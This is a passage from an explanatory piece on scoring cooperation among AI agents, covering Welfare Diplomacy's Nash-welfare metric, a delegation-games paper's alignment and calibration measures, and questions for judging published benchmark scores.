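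The proportion of agents who cooperate has no reward unit, so multiplying one agent's payoffs can't change it. But this score doesn't measure how much anyone gains. If making a deal counts as cooperative, a seller who values a bike at $30 and a buyer who values it at $80 get the maximum score whether they agree on $31 or $55. A deal with a total gain of only $1 gets the same score. In the warehouse, the two priority rules could both count as cooperative, and then the score would not help the manager choose between them.

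Without an exchange rate between agents' payoffs, designers have to use their own judgement to decide what counts as cooperation before the test. This is easier in a haggling game than in an open-ended situation where the agents might invent a new arrangement. For example, a worker who refuses to join a strike might be undermining colleagues or protecting customers, and whether the designer labels the refusal as cooperation depends on whose gains they have in mind.

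Smith and colleagues call the protocol an ideal that the contest could only approximate. The contest ranked agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and chose the winner by having the top five play with each other. Agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

### Putting welfare into the rules of a game

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to capture 18 wins. The game is zero-sum, so the total payoff can't measure cooperation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules so that players can all do well. Each year, a player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Disbanding an army therefore earns points but makes the player easier to attack. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to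 maximise its own points.

The designers considered an alternative to Welfare Points, which was to keep the old rules and give each player the square root of its number of centres. This would also have made the game non-zero-sum, but players could have done well by occupying free centres and then standing still. Welfare Points require players to coordinate on disarmament too, which makes the game a better test of cooperation.

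Mukobi and colleagues score a group by the seventh root of the product of the players' points per year, a form of Nash welfare with the disagreement point at 0. If six players get 5 points a year and one gets nothing, the average is about 4.3, but this score is 0. If all seven get 3, both figures are 3. For comparison, they wrote a policy in which the players divide the centres peacefully, with five each for six players and four for the seventh, and disband all their units in the first year. This policy scores about 4.84.

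Every player earns points by the same formula, so an evaluator could have added the points instead of multiplying them. Multiplying gives more weight to gains by players who have little, but the product is 0 whenever any player gets nothing, so it can't distinguish between those outcomes. A player also wouldn't necessarily get 0 if negotiations failed, so the product doesn't measure gains from agreement.

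Mukobi and colleagues tested models from 2023. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 scored higher than random play, and GPT-4 did best. But a single opponent programmed to attack once the others had disarmed could exploit them. The models failed to defend themselves and kept acting as if its intentions were peaceful even after the attacks began. The paper therefore reports both group welfare and how much a player gains by exploiting the others. A high welfare score from games between copies doesn't show that the cooperation would last against a player that tries to exploit it.

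### When agents play on behalf of people

If agents act for people, a high score for the agents matters only if the people benefit. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* studies this problem with two payoff tables, one for the agents and one for the people, called principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road, and are slower if they choose the same one.

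| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, coast | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Coast, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Coast, coast | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car gets more on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The cars' total is then 6 out of a possible 8, and the passengers' total is 5 out of a possible 10.

**Normalisation.** To compare a car's preferences with its passenger's, the paper first removes the arbitrary zero and unit from each utility function u:

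normalised u = (u − c)/m(u − c).

Here c is a central value of u, and m is the magnitude of what remains after subtracting c. If u is constant, its normalised version is 0. The paper's experiments use the mean for c and straight-line distance for m, which amounts to variance normalisation. Its worked example uses the midpoint for c and the largest distance from it for m, so every scale runs from −1 to 1. In that example, the magnitudes are 3 for each car, 1 for the first passenger and 3 for the second.

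An agent's individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between its normalised utility and its principal's. It is 1 if their preferences are the same and 0 if they are opposite. The first car scores 1/3 because it likes the motorway and its passenger prefers the coast. The second scores 5/6. Rescaling a car's or a passenger's payoffs doesn't change these scores.

**Collective alignment.** This measures how similar the agents' preferences are to each other. Let mᵢ be agent i's magnitude, M the sum of all the magnitudes, and μ the sum of the agents' centred utilities divided by M. Then

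collective alignment = 1 − Σ (mᵢ/M) · (distance between μ and agent i's normalised utility).

It equals 1 only if all agents have the same preferences. For the two cars it is 1/3.

Unlike individual alignment, collective alignment depends on reward scales, because it weights each agent's distance from the sum μ by the magnitude of that agent's payoffs. Multiplying the first car's payoffs by 10 raises collective alignment from 0.33 to 0.78, although both cars still prefer the same outcomes. The first car's payoffs now make up most of μ, so its distance from μ is small, and that distance gets most of the weight. In the paper, agents with stronger preferences are meant to count for more, and the measure is required to stay the same only when the ranking by total welfare does. But if the factor of 10 is accidental, a reader could mistake two cars in conflict for a cooperative pair.

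An agent's individual capability measures how close its action is to the best response to the other agents' actions. Collective capability measures how much of the welfare lost in the worst equilibrium the agents can recover by cooperating. Agents with the maximum score on both reach the highest average agent utility.

**Calibration.** The paper proves that if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences, the outcome with the highest total for the agents is Pareto efficient for the principals, because the agents' total is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities with positive weights. To guarantee that this outcome also gives the principals their highest total, the paper adds the condition that the agents' magnitudes are proportional to the principals'.

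Suppose different firms own the warehouse's forklift and sweeper, and a pallet is worth as much to the first as a clean bay is to the second. Each robot has its owner's preferences, but the sweeper's designer has multiplied its rewards by 10. Capable robots that maximise their collective return will give the sweeper priority. The owners' total is then 9 when it could have been 10, but a benchmark that measured the robots' collective return would give them a perfect score.

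The paper defines a calibration ratio rᵢ for each pair, the principal's magnitude divided by the agent's. These are 1 for the forklift and 0.1 for the sweeper. It then proves an upper limit on how far the principals' average falls short of its maximum. The limit adds up a term for individual misalignment, a term for limited capability and a remainder for unequal ratios:

R = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r*) · (agent i's utility in the principals' best outcome − its utility in the actual one),

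where r* is a number between the smallest and largest ratios. If all the ratios are equal, R can be 0. In the warehouse the first two terms are 0, and R is at least 2.25, while the owners' average actually falls short by 0.5. The limit holds but isn't tight.

The paper's main test used 25 random games at each setting, with about ten outcomes each, and varied one of the four measures while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, and alignment made more difference than capability in these small games. Further tests with up to 1,000 outcomes showed the same overall pattern, though the theoretical limits became looser. In simulations with four pairs, unequal calibration ratios could leave the principals with less than their maximum welfare even when the agents were fully aligned and had maximised their own.

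The paper also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, since agents that always play the same way never show what else they could have achieved. But the samples included the principals' payoffs as numbers on a common scale, which real users don't provide. A developer who gives all agents rewards of equal magnitude meets the calibration condition only if the users' utilities are also equal in magnitude, and checking this again requires comparing utility between people.

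The paper acknowledges that artificial agents' utilities may have no common unit. It treats the weighted sum of these utilities as describing the trade-offs the agents make, and suggests that principals' instructions or exchange rates between goods could determine those trade-offs.

### Questions to ask of a published score

1. **Whose gains does the score include?** It might cover all players, only the agents under test, or the people they act for. If it leaves someone out, look for that group's returns.
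2. **What earns a point, and is it the same for every agent?** If roles or tastes differ, look for separate returns and work out the exchange rate at which the verdict would reverse.
3. **What did the researchers normalise?** Scaling each environment affects the overall ranking of methods, while scaling each agent affects whose gains count. Check which baselines set the ends of the scale, and whether one very bad baseline makes everything else look good.
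4. **Could an agent score well without cooperating?** Results for scenarios that require cooperation should appear separately from the rest. A video of the agents playing can also help, as it did in Coins.
5. **Who were the other players?** Copies of the same agent, cooperative strangers and exploiters test different things.
6. **What would a perfect score mean?** It might mean that everyone chose a strategy labelled cooperative, or that the agents' rewards had the largest possible total. For agents that act for people, ask what evidence connects that total with the users' gains.
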